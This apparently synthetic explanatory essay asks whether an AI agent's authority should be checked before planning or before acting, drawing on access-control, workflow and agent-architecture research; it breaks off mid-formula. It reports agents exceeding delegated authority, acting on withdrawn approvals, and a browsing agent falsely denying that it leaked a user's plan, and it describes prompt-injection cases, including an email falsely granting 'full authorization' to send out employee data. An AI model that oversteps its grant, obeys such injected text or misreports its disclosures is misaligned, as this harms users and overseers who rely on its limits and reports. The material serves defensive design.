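# Whether an AI agent should verify its authority before planning or only before acting

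## The question and the places where a check can sit

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. A user states a goal, such as booking a trip or preparing a report, and the agent decides which files to open, which services to use and in what order. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests by the model to run a program or service, such as one that sends an email. An agent can usually do many things that its principal never agreed to, so something has to check whether the principal has allowed a given step. That check could happen when the task arrives, while the agent plans, when the plan is finished, or just before each action.

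It isn't obvious whether an agent's authority should be checked before it plans or only before it acts. Before planning, nothing has gone wrong yet, but nobody knows what the agent will do. Just before an action, a check can cover the recipient, the content and the amount, but by then the agent has read documents, built a plan and perhaps revealed a lot to outsiders. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), which proposes a formal model of agent permissions, describes an agent as working "under authority granted before the plan existed, while the world changes". Older software mostly avoided this problem because programmers fixed in advance which requests a program could make. An agent decides on its requests as it works, and it sometimes exceeds its authority. In the tests reported in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents did so in 19.2% of delegated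 tasks.

### Authority, grants and approvals

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example that covers most of the subject. An assistant has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to Alice, a contact at a partner organisation. It could process the records locally or upload them to an outside analysis service. One of the documents it retrieves contains an instruction to send Bob a copy. Alice's address changes after the assistant looks it up but before it sends the report.

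The assistant's mail tool will send any text to any address. That is a capability, in the everyday sense of what the agent is technically able to do. The agent's authority is narrower: the resources it may use and the effects it may produce. Passwords and access tokens don't settle the matter either. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that an agent can hold a perfectly valid token and still lack delegated authority for the request it is making. An action outside that authority is overreach whether or not it does harm, so copying Bob would count even if Bob turned out to be a trustworthy colleague. (Security engineers also use "capability" in a nearly opposite sense, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access something.)

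A grant is the part of the principal's authority that the agent receives for one task, with its conditions. It might cover only these records, this summary and Alice, and perhaps only for today. An approval is an explicit yes from the principal or a reviewer, either to one sensitive action or to a wider grant. The assistant's grant might let it draft the report freely but require a manager's approval before the report goes outside the organization.

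Agents often do more than their approvals cover. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories from three deployed agent products, for flaws that have all since been fixed. In five of them, the facts behind an approval had changed by the time the agent acted. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the agent did. Checking later would not by itself have helped with those twelve, because the checker also had to compare the approval with the exact effect of the action.

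### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop, and each kind of check has a natural place in it.

| Step | In the report task | Check that falls here |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the task | The user asks for the report | Early check, before the agent reads or plans anything |
| Gather information | The assistant opens records and looks up Alice | Action check on each lookup |
| Plan | It chooses local or outside processing | Plan check, on candidate plans or on the finished one |
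| Call tools | It runs the analysis and prepares the email | Action check, just before each call takes effect |
| Produce effects | The report reaches its recipient | Too late for any check on that action |

The steps rarely run in such a neat order. The agent revises its plan as results come back, so an earlier plan check may apply to a plan the agent no longer follows.

Wei and Xiong's model shows how little separates a plan check from an action check apart from time. Write *C* for the set of effects the grant permits, and κ(*c*) for the set of effects a tool call *c* could have. A plan made of calls *c*₁ to *c*ₙ passes the plan check if

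κ(*c*₁) ∪ … ∪ κ(*c*ₙ) ⊆ *C*,

and a single call passes the action check if κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*. A union of sets lies inside *C* exactly when every one of the sets does. So for a fixed plan and fixed facts these are the same test. They come apart because the agent changes its plan, a tool's behaviour changes between versions, or the principal withdraws the grant. Wei and Xiong keep both. The plan check shows early on whether the whole job fits the grant or needs a wider one, and the action check is the one they rely on to protect execution. (Spending limits need extra bookkeeping, since two purchases can each be fine and jointly exceed the budget.)

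### Gathering information is already action

An agent that reads the web before it acts is already sending information out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address requested, and that websites commonly log those addresses. An address can contain private data, which the website then receives.

An agent can reveal a secret by opening a web page, even if the page's address contains nothing secret. In one test from *AgentTell* (2026), a study of what browsing agents leak through their behaviour, Anthropic's model Claude opened a website's guide for Premium subscribers, then told the user that it had not shared the name of the user's plan with the site. The site's log had recorded the request for the guide, which was enough to reveal the plan. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent's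 final message flatly denied disclosing the information. An agent that doesn't count opening a page as a disclosure is unlikely to check its authority before opening one.

Searches can also reveal private information in combination. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which deals with research agents that mix private files with public web searches, gives the example of an agent that searches for a health company's patient satisfaction rate in a particular quarter, then searches for how "87% patient satisfaction" compares with the industry. Anyone who sees both queries can work out the company's private figure. A checker that looks at each query separately would probably pass both, so an action check here needs a record of earlier actions.

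Surapani and colleagues count reads as well as writes among the actions that need authority. This complicates a check before planning, because an agent often has to look around before anyone can tell what permissions the job needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first, letting the agent use what it learns to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and treating any wider access as a separate request for approval. The early check then only determines what the agent may look at.

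### The position of a check and the identity of the checker

Who or what makes a check is a separate question from when it happens. The checker can be the agent's own reasoning, a second model, fixed rules in software, or a person, and nearly any of these can check at any point in the loop. A person can make an early check by reading the request before the agent starts, or an action check by clicking "approve" on every email. Software can compare either a plan or a single call with a list of permitted effects.

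Many disputes about when to check are really about who or what does the checking. For example, the objection that people tire of approval prompts applies to action checks done by a person, but not to those done by a software rule that makes the same comparison in under a millisecond. The worry that the model might get fooled applies at any point where the model does the checking, though more strongly once it has read something hostile.

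Santos-Grueiro's experiments show how much the checker matters when the check's position stays the same. Five language models were told to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the experimenters withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. When no signal of this reached the models, all five mostly made the change anyway. A prompt notice stopped nearly all such actions for three of the models and fewer for the other two. A service that tested the rule itself at the moment of writing let none through. This last result was guaranteed, because the service and the scoring used the same rule, but it shows that the models lacked fresh information, and without it an instruction to check just before acting is of little use.

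### Least privilege and complete mediation

Much of the current argument rests on two computer security principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. The paper also warns against saving effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because if authority changes, someone has to update every remembered result.

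Least privilege favours early decisions, since the limits have to be in place before the work begins. This is awkward for agents, because the permissions a job needs depend on the plan the agent picks. Complete mediation favours checking each action, and under it an early check looks like the kind of remembered result that "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" treats with scepticism. A system can follow both principles by setting tight limits at the start and testing every action against them, but a designer who can include only one kind of check still has to choose.

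### Prompt injection and the check-to-use gap

Prompt injection is text in outside data that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The line about Bob is a mild case. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to the way a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without enforcing a boundary between the user's instructions and the contents of a retrieved file. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve this problem, and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

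Some attacks make false claims about the agent's authority. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which was a dull email about restructuring. Its action items state that the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, then give directions for submitting an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. If a model checks its authority after reading this email, the false authorization is part of the evidence it considers.

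The check-to-use gap is the time between a check and the action it covers, during which the facts checked can change. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They found a possible gap in 56 of them, where a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed since. None of the tasks involved an actual attack. The gap between the two steps averaged 1.7 seconds in their Slack tests, but it is far longer when a plan waits overnight for a manager's approval.

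Authority, like facts, can change between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a software release. The owner then withdraws the only approval, but the files haven't changed, so a check on file versions passes and the release goes out. Checking authority just before acting shortens the gap, but closes it only if the service checks authority and carries out the action in one indivisible step.

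### The report, check by check

The use of an outside service is easiest to catch by checking the plan. The checker can compare two candidate plans and see, before any record leaves, that one keeps the records in-house and the other sends them to a third party. In Wei and Xiong's version of the case, the system offers the local plan first and presents the other as an explicit request for a wider grant, naming the disclosure. A check before planning would catch the problem only if the principal had thought to rule out outside services, which people may well not do. A check before acting could still stop the upload, but by then the agent has a half-finished job built around the outside service, and the checker can't tell from comparing one call with the grant that a local alternative exists.

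The line about Bob is harder to catch, because an early check runs before anyone has opened the document. That check can still limit the recipient to Alice and leave later checks to enforce the limit. If the assistant reads the document while planning, Bob appears in the plan, and a plan check can remove him. If it reads the document later, only the action check remains, and whether it stops the message to Bob depends on how much of the original limit has survived. Zhou and Zhang describe a mail service that receives only a general permission to send mail. The permission is valid, but the restriction to Alice has been lost, so the message to Bob passes. The report can also reach Bob if the grant is too loose. Wei and Xiong point out that if the principal named both Alice and Bob as acceptable recipients, an injected line can direct the report to Bob without breaching the grant.

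Only the action check can catch Alice's change of address, because the old address was still correct at both earlier points, and it can do so only if the checker looks up the address again. If the checker just compares the outgoing address with the one approved that morning, the two will match, and the report will go to a dead mailbox or to whoever has the address now. A fresh lookup can also fail, because if an attacker can edit the directory, the newest entry may be false. Once the message has arrived, withdrawing the grant can stop further messages but cannot recall this one.

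### What changes with the position of the check

The position of the check affects the agent's deliberation, the information it sees and reveals, and how easily someone can manipulate it.

If an agent checks its authority before planning, a refusal saves it from planning work it isn't allowed to do, and a limit steers its search towards plans that comply. But a limit set that early can also exclude a harmless plan that nobody foresaw. If the agent checks only before acting, it has already settled on an approach by the time it is refused, and it must start again, ask for more authority or look for a way around the refusal.

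Checking early seems better for limiting exposure, at least for a task that the agent should not do at all. If the assistant had no authority to use the records, a refusal when the task arrives means it never opens them or sends a revealing search. For a legitimate task, the advantage is less clear because the checker may need some of the same information to decide well.

The choice of checker matters most when someone tries to manipulate the agent. Before the agent reads any outside text, its context contains nothing from a stranger that could sway the decision. Afterward, that text can influence a check made by the agent's own reasoning, but a software rule that compares the recipient with the grant will refuse Bob however persuasive the document was.

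## What workflow engines show about checking a whole plan and checking each step

A workflow engine is software that takes a job through a fixed series of steps and hands each step to a person or a program. Organizations use them for routine business such as paying invoices. *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (Crampton, 2005) gives the example of a purchase with six steps. Someone creates an order and a more senior person approves it. When the goods arrive, one person signs for them and another countersigns. Someone then enters the payment and a more senior person approves it. The engine keeps the steps in order and enforces the rules about who may do them.

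Workflow engines are a simpler setting than an AI agent's, because designers write down the steps before any job begins. The remaining unknowns are who will do each step and whether that person will still have permission when the time comes. Because there are so few unknowns, researchers can prove when a plan check and an action check must give different results. Nearly all the evidence is formal work of this kind with small worked examples, so it doesn't cover how a language model reacts to a refusal or how often real offices get stuck.

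### Permissions that start and end with a step

Traditional access control amounts to a table of who may do what to which object, and each entry stays until an administrator removes it. A clerk who needs to edit one refund file on Tuesday can usually still edit it on Friday. Atluri and Huang (1996), in *An Authorization Model for Workflows*, tied permission to the running task instead. People should have access to the objects they need only while they carry out the task, so the system has to grant privileges when the task starts and revoke them when it ends.

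Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, had the same aim. They warned that without automatic management, most permissions would be turned on too early or too late and would probably stay on long after the work was over. As they describe Atluri and Huang's model, an authorization means only that someone holds a privilege on an object for a certain time interval. Their own basic unit is modeled on a signature on a paper form and includes more than that. It has a group of people who could sign, the one person who does, and the set of permissions the signature turns on.

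The difference shows in what counts as a permission. In the traditional table, the set of permissions *P* is a subset of *S* × *O* × *A*, so each entry names a subject, an object and an action. Thomas and Sandhu extend this to

*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A* × *U* × *AS*,

where *U* holds limits on use and validity and *AS* identifies the signature that the permission came from. A clerk might have permission to issue one refund check, once, under the approval for one particular claim. Each use lowers the count, and at zero the permission switches off. A signature can also go on hold, which freezes every permission that depends on it until someone reinstates it or revokes it for good. The paper is a conceptual framework, and it leaves the policy language and the enforcement machinery to later work.

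Permissions like these make an early check harder to define. Most of them are still switched off before the job starts, so the checker has to work out whether each person could get permission when their step comes, rather than look up whether they have it now.

Some actions also last long enough for the facts to change partway through. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) separates decisions made before a use from decisions made during it. The model covers three kinds of test: authorizations, which depend on facts about the user and the object; obligations, such as agreeing to terms before reading a document; and conditions, such as the time of day. Using something can also change the facts that the next decision relies on. If a member of a digital music library pays by the hour, the system can log each session when it ends. If the member has prepaid credit, the system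 has to reduce the balance while the music plays and be able to stop the music when the credit runs out.

Combining the kind and timing of the decision with the timing of these updates gives 24 cases, of which Park and Sandhu consider 16 useful in practice. They drop the case where the system decides only beforehand but updates its records during use, because no decision would use the new values until the next request. Their example of a decision during use is a repeated check for revocation, which can end access partway through. They noted that systems rarely implemented this at the time. If an agent checks its authority only just before an hour-long upload, it will miss a revocation that happens during the upload.

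### A job that passes each check and still can't finish

Suppose a payment takes three steps: prepare, approve and pay. The person who prepares it must not approve it. Ann may prepare or approve, Bob may only prepare, and Carl may only pay.

Ann is free first and asks to prepare the payment. A check on that step alone passes, because she has permission to prepare it and hasn't broken the rule about approving, since nobody has approved anything yet. She prepares the payment, but only Ann has permission to approve it, and the rule now bars her because she prepared it. The job is stuck, even though nobody exceeded their authority and every step check was correct.

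A plan check covers all three steps before the first one begins. Only Ann can approve the payment, so someone else has to prepare it, and that has to be Bob. The engine assigns the steps to Bob, Ann and Carl, and the payment goes through.

Unlike in Wei and Xiong's model, the two checks give different results here even when the plan and the facts are fixed, because the rule concerns a pair of steps. If the engine checks one step at a time, it can't find the conflict until it reaches the second step of the pair, and by then Ann has already ruled out the only way to complete the plan.

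*Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) treats a workflow that can't be executed as a denial of service. Such a workflow can also become a problem of authority, because when a payment is stuck, people may be tempted to waive the rule that blocked it. Crampton notes that researchers had already considered overriding constraints when a workflow could not complete.

Crampton lists three questions that an engine could ask when someone requests a step:

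- Does this person have permission to do the step?
- Would it satisfy every rule that links the step to earlier ones?
- Could the rest of the workflow still finish?

For Ann's request to prepare, the answers are yes, yes and no. Crampton calls a system "enforcement compliant" if it guarantees a yes to the first two questions, and "completion compliant" if it guarantees a yes to all three. A completion-compliant engine would refuse Ann's request when she asked to start. This is an action check because of when it happens, but it avoids the deadlock as well as a plan check made in advance. Both checks avoid it by considering the remaining steps, which a workflow engine can do at any time because it has them on file.

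A larger example in the same paper has five tasks, four employees and five rules linking the tasks. There are 144 ways to give every task to someone with permission to do it, but only 10 of them, about 7%, satisfy all the rules. In one case, an employee asks to do the third task, has permission and would break no rule by doing it. The engine should still refuse, because someone more senior has to do the fifth task, and the only more senior person is needed for the second task, which rules that person out of the fifth. If the firm had another person at the top level, the engine could grant the same request. Having more staff generally helps, and with 32 employees in the same mix of roles, the share of possible assignments that satisfy the rules rises to about 27%.

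### Finding a valid plan

The general form of Ann's problem is the workflow satisfiability problem. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) describes a workflow by a set of steps *S*, a set of users *U*, an order ≤ on the steps, a relation *A* ⊆ *S* × *U* listing who may do which step, and a set of constraints *C*. A plan π: *S* → *U* assigns each step to one user. It is valid if (*s*, π(*s*)) ∈ *A* for every step *s* and π satisfies every constraint in *C*. The problem is to find a valid plan or show that none exists.

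For the payment,

*A* = {(prepare, Ann), (prepare, Bob), (approve, Ann), (pay, Carl)},

and the only constraint is π(prepare) ≠ π(approve). *A* allows two plans, Ann–Ann–Carl and Bob–Ann–Carl, and the constraint removes the first.

Trying every possibility soon becomes hopeless, because *n* users and *k* steps allow *n*ᵏ plans. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly confirm that a proposed plan is valid, but nobody knows a way to find one that is fast in every case. It remains so even if every constraint has the simple form of Ann's, that two steps must go to different people. The proof turns a well-known hard problem, coloring a graph so that no two connected points share a color, into a staffing problem. Each point becomes a step, each color becomes a person, and each connection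 becomes a demand for two different people. (Crampton's 2005 paper had offered a fast algorithm for the completion question. Wang and Li found that it was wrong, and confirmed the error with Crampton.)

This is less bad than it sounds. Wang and Li point out that the graph-coloring construction produces workflows with many more steps than staff, which is rare in real organizations. When the number of steps is small, the problem is manageable. For common constraints, including the one in Ann's case, Crampton and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as

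2ᵏ(*c* + *n*²),

where *c* is the number of constraints. With 10 steps, 100 people and 20 constraints, brute force faces 10²⁰ plans, while this expression comes to about 10 million. They also show that some exponential growth in the number of steps is unavoidable, even with only two users, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Richer rules make a whole plan harder to check. Wang and Li allow constraints based on any relation between people, such as a conflict of interest, and show that very probably no algorithm for the general problem can then confine the exponential growth in running time to the number of steps. Crampton and colleagues give such an algorithm for rules that follow an organization's structure, such as a requirement that two people belong to the same unit.

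### Planning first and checking again

An earlier system, described in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, 1999), combined both kinds of check. In the paper's tax refund example, a clerk prepares a refund check, two managers vote on it, a third collects the votes, and a second clerk issues or voids the check. Before the job starts, a planner works out which roles can take which tasks and then, where necessary, which people can.

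The planner skips the search for individuals in any role that has people to spare. In the example, the clerical tasks need at most two refund clerks, or three with a safety margin of one. The office has four, so the engine can pick clerks as it goes. But it has only two general managers, Ken and Meg. When the planner checks only roles, it accepts a run in which general managers cast both votes and also collect them. That run needs three people, so the plan fails when the planner tries to assign individuals.

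Bertino and colleagues' engine still checks each task when someone starts it. As each task ends, the engine deletes the assignments that the completed task rules out, so the next check mostly involves looking up the assignments that remain. If a task fails or has to run more often than expected, the engine may have to plan again. In the worst case, the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Bertino and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because workflows have few tasks and an organization may run the same workflow tens of thousands of times.

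How often an engine has to solve the problem depends partly on how it hands out work. According to Crampton and colleagues, engines that assign everyone when the job begins can run the algorithm once, ahead of time. Others assign people only to steps that are ready to start, or let staff pick from a pool of ready steps. These engines have to solve a new version of the problem each time someone is assigned or picks a step, with each finished step fixed to the person who did it. So an engine may have to repeat the plan check throughout the job even if nobody's permissions change.

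### When Ann loses her role

Now suppose the payment starts according to plan. Bob prepares it at nine, and at ten Ann moves to another department and loses her permission to approve it. The plan was valid when the engine made it, and it still names Ann as the approver. The engine will let her approve the payment unless it looks up her permissions when that step starts.

The refusal prevents the overreach, but nobody gets paid. To complete the payment, the engine has to return to the planning problem with Bob fixed as the preparer. Under that constraint nobody can approve, so someone has to appoint a new approver.

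If Ann loses her role after she approves the payment but before Carl pays it, a check on Carl's step still passes, because Carl's own permission hasn't changed. Whether Ann's approval still counts depends on the organization's policy. Thomas and Sandhu's model can represent either policy, because Ann's signature can activate Carl's permission to pay. If the organization revokes or suspends the signature, the same happens to Carl's permission.

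An organization could also plan for such losses in advance. Wang and Li define three levels of resilience to the absence of up to *t* people. In static resilience, the people are missing before the job starts. In decremental resilience, they can drop out during the job and don't return. In dynamic resilience, they come and go, with at most *t* missing at once. Wang and Li describe the last two as a game in which one player removes people before each step, and the other has to choose a step and find someone to do it.

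The payment office isn't resilient to even one absence, because losing Ann, Bob or Carl stops the job. If Dana joins and may do any of the three steps, the office can cope with any one person being away from the start. It can also cope with one person leaving partway, if the engine assigns the steps well. If Ann prepares the payment and Dana then leaves, nobody can approve it, but if Bob prepares it, either Ann or Dana can. Asking Crampton's completion question would not have revealed this problem, because a job that Ann prepared could still finish while Dana was in the office. If absences rotate, even good assignments may not be enough. If Bob is away on the first day, Ann or Dana has to prepare the payment, and if the other one is away on the second day, nobody can approve it.

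Checking for static resilience is at least as hard as finding a valid plan. Checking for the other two levels is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder still. The computation needed to plan for every possible loss of authority therefore grows quickly. A fresh check at each step takes much less computation, but it can only detect a loss of authority, not make up for it.

### What carries over to agents

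Bertino and colleagues sort rules by when a system can evaluate them, and this is the idea that transfers most easily. A system can evaluate static rules without executing the workflow, dynamic rules only during execution, and hybrid rules partly beforehand. The same categories apply to the assistant that has to send a report to Alice.

| Kind of rule | Tax refund | Report task | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
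| Static | The workflow must involve at least three roles | The assistant may not have a payment tool | Once, before the start |
| Hybrid | Two different managers must vote | Only Alice may receive the report | On the plan, and again at the step |
| Dynamic | A clerk whose attempts fail more than four times must stop | The assistant must stop after three failed deliveries | Only during the run |

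Hybrid rules are the interesting ones for an agent because, even after a plan passes, the system still has to check the message that actually goes out.

Permissions with a use count also carry over well from workflow engines to agents. An agent's tool calls can pass through software that counts them, so a grant to send one email can expire after one email. Revoking permissions and enforcing limits shared by several agents require additional mechanisms.

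The completion question is much harder to apply to agents. An engine can answer it because every remaining step is already specified. An agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so the set *S* in the satisfiability problem isn't settled yet. Crampton and colleagues' definition also excludes loops, but agents are designed to run in a loop. A system can check whatever plan the agent currently has, but whether the job can still finish then depends on the model's prediction of what is left to do.

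Another difference is that a workflow engine is given the steps and searches for people to perform them, whereas a single agent is already assigned the work and searches for steps, ideally ones within its grant. Choosing who performs each step becomes a problem again when several agents share a job and one has to approve another's work. Wang and Li note that a rule requiring two different people to act, which is meant to deter fraud, is less effective if the two are close relatives, because they are more likely to collude. A similar weakness may arise when two agents run on the same language model, because a document that fools the one preparing a payment could well fool the one approving it. A constraint that only compares the agents' names would not prevent this.

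Bertino and colleagues could justify a planner that needed a lot of computation because an organization would reuse its results many times. An agent may write a plan for one job and never use it again, so a thorough search has to be worth the computation for that job alone. An agent might also have to open the invoice before it could plan, whereas the workflow engine can assign Bob, Ann and Carl using only a staff list and a set of rules.

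The workflow models also don't help with prompt injection, because the documents in a workflow don't determine its steps. An invoice containing the sentence "also pay Bob" can mislead the person reading it, but it can't add a payment step to the engine's list. An agent that plans after reading the same invoice might add one.

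## How agent architectures order obligation, commitment and planning

An agent has to find its own steps, so the order in which it considers its commitments, obligations and options affects which plans it looks at. Philosophers and computer scientists studied this ordering long before language models existed, mostly through formal designs and simulated worlds. Some newer systems feed permissions directly into planning.

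### Commitments as a filter

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) started from the fact that thinking takes time. If an agent weighs every option at every moment, the world may change before it finishes. So they proposed that an agent's existing plans should limit the options it considers.

In their design, one component proposes ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options when something changes in the environment. A compatibility filter then compares every option with the existing plans. The agent deliberates about the compatible options, and the ones it chooses become new intentions. Incompatible options are normally rejected, but a filter override runs in parallel and checks for conditions important enough to justify reconsidering a plan. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the agent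 deliberates about whether to switch, and it may still keep its old plan.

Whether an option is compatible with an agent's plans can depend on details the agent hasn't settled yet. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch rules out buying a book with cash, but not with a credit card. They want plans to stay partial in this way because the details of a distant plan are often not worth working out.

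The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, so it will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones. The override makes mistakes too. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this is unavoidable, because an override that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani suggests that the agent reconsider when an incompatible option looks valuable enough on some dimension the agent can assess with almost no computation.

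A grant could work as a filter of this kind. The assistant preparing the report for Alice could treat "the records stay in-house" as settled and never consider outside services. Checking its authority for each option as it comes up during planning would save deliberation as well as prevent overreach.

The override applies less well to authority. An agent can drop its own commitment for something better, but a grant of authority belongs to the principal, so even an excellent reason to exceed it is only a reason to ask for approval. Bratman and colleagues present a design rather than an experiment, so their paper supports the idea that a filter can save work but not any particular estimate of how much.

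### Giving obligations a place in the order

In 2001, Jan Broersen and colleagues proposed BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires), an architecture with a separate component for obligations. Each of the four components holds if-then rules. The agent starts with what it has observed and looks for the highest-priority rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict anything it has already accepted. It adds that conclusion and repeats the search until no rule adds anything new. The agent then plans for the goals among the conclusions it has accepted.

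Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, and each order defines a type of agent. "Realistic" agents put beliefs first, so that no desire or obligation can override what they take to be true. A "social" agent puts obligations before desires, and a "selfish" agent does the opposite.

Suppose the assistant has observed that the records are confidential and that the report is urgent. It has these rules:

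| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief | With the outside service, the report will be ready at noon |
| Belief | Without the outside service, the report will be ready in the evening |
| Obligation | If the records are confidential, don't use the outside service |
| Desire | If the report is urgent, use the outside service |

Under the social order, no belief rule applies yet, so the obligation rule goes first and adds "don't use the outside service". A belief rule then applies, and the assistant concludes that the report will be ready in the evening. The desire rule would contradict what the assistant has already accepted, so it has no effect.

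With the selfish order, the assistant has the same facts and obligation as the other agent, but it applies the desire rule first and adds "use the outside service". It concludes that the report will be ready at noon, and the obligation rule is blocked.

A subtler problem arises when intentions rank above obligations. If the assistant committed to the outside service yesterday, before anyone marked the records as confidential, that commitment blocks the new obligation, even if the assistant ranks obligations above desires. An agent has a similar problem if it checks its authority while planning and then sticks to the plan whatever it learns later.

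The order in BOID sets priority, which is not quite the same as timing, because an agent can consult its obligations very early and still let something else outrank them. The obligations are also rules inside the agent, so they depend on the agent knowing about them, and no outside software enforces them. A language model has no explicit ranking of this kind. A designer can write one into its instructions, but would need to measure whether the model follows it.

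### How often to reconsider

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments in 1991 on how often an agent should rethink its commitments. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced. In the original version, as Cariani describes it, a lone agent moves around and scores points by filling holes of different values. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, holes appeared and vanished, so the agent had to pick one, plan a route and arrive before it was gone.

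The experiments varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it reconsidered. "Cautious" agents reconsidered after every step, "normal" agents after four, and "bold" agents only after finishing the plan. An agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the total value of the holes that had appeared.

When the world changed slowly and planning took time, the bold agents did best, because the cautious ones kept making new plans that were no better than the old ones. If making a plan takes as long as two moves, for example, a cautious agent spends two-thirds of its time planning, and one that reconsiders every four moves spends a third. As the world sped up, bold agents increasingly headed for holes that no longer existed, and the cautious agents overtook them. When planning took no time, cautious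 agents lost no time by replanning. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to events, and found that bold agents did better if they reacted when their target disappeared.

Part of this applies to authority. An agent has less need to recheck a grant that rarely changes. A notice of revocation is more useful than a fixed schedule of checks, but only if the notice arrives. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, models that received no signal mostly acted on withdrawn approvals.

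But the case for boldness is weaker when the agent is rechecking authority. Comparing a tool call with a grant takes far less computation than making a new plan, unless the checker is a person. A Tileworld agent that misses a hole loses a few points and can make them up elsewhere, but an agent that sends confidential records to the wrong person can't make up for it by sending the next nine reports correctly. Tileworld's average score doesn't show how often such an error is acceptable.

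### The permissions depend on the plan

A more basic problem with checking authority before planning is that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan, which does not exist yet. Rechecking more often does not solve this.

Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on planning. For a goal *g*, let Π_q(*g*) be the candidate plans that reach a quality threshold *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and *G* the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

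π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

In their version of the report task, the outside-service plan also retrieves a broader dataset than the local plan does. The two plans then compare like this:

| Permission | Local plan needs it | Outside-service plan needs it | In the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the in-house analysis | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the broader dataset | No | Yes | No |
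| Upload data to the outside service | No | Yes | No |
| Send the summary to Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The local plan satisfies the condition, and the outside-service plan fails it twice. If both plans are good enough, the assistant can take the local one without asking for permission. Every permission in the outside-service plan may be essential to that plan without being essential to the task.

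The principal could also try to set the permissions before either plan exists. If the principal grants everything that some adequate plan might need, the grant includes all five rows, even the upload. If the principal grants only what every adequate plan needs, the assistant can read the approved records and write to Alice, but it can't analyze anything, so it can't carry out either plan. The right grant for the local plan has three rows, and it's hard to see how anyone would choose them without having thought of that plan.

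An early check can still be useful. The request requires sending the report to Alice, so if the grant forbids contacting her, no plan can work and the assistant can refuse before opening any records. More generally, refusal is correct if some permission belongs to *A*(π) for every adequate plan π but not to *G*. The absence of such a permission doesn't show that the task is authorized, because a grant can contain everything the plans have in common and still be too small for any of them. An early check can therefore establish that some tasks are unauthorized, but establishing that a task is authorized generally requires finding a plan. Workflow satisfiability is already hard when the steps are known and only the people have to be assigned, and here the steps have to be found too.

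A lot depends on *q*. If the in-house analysis isn't accurate enough, the only plan left is to use the outside service, which doesn't fit the grant. Zhou and Zhang would then have the system propose a specific change to the grant, offer a lesser result or ask for clarification. An agent that sets its quality threshold too high could turn almost any restriction into a reason to request more access, so the principal has an interest in both the threshold and the permissions.

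It may also be unclear which plan uses less authority. One plan might read sensitive files locally while another discloses less sensitive ones to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest that in such cases the system present the adequate plans with their tradeoffs, because it has no neutral way to rank them.

### Planners that take authority as an input

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's authority both after the agent has made a plan and before each action. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make, and a solver works out the smallest set of permissions that covers them. The user approves any missing permissions for one operation, for the session or permanently. Software then checks each call against the approved permissions before passing it on.

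Its permissions are OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already use when someone connects an outside app. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations belong to more than one bundle, so choosing the narrowest bundle for each call separately can grant too much access. Suppose a plan needs operations *a* and *b*. Bundle X allows *a* and two others, bundle Y allows *b* and two others, and bundle Z allows *a*, *b* and two others. Choosing the narrowest bundle for each call gives X and Y, which together allow six operations, while Z alone covers both calls and allows only four.

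The solver avoids this by considering all the calls together. It sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it grants bundle *v* and to 0 if not, and minimizes

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

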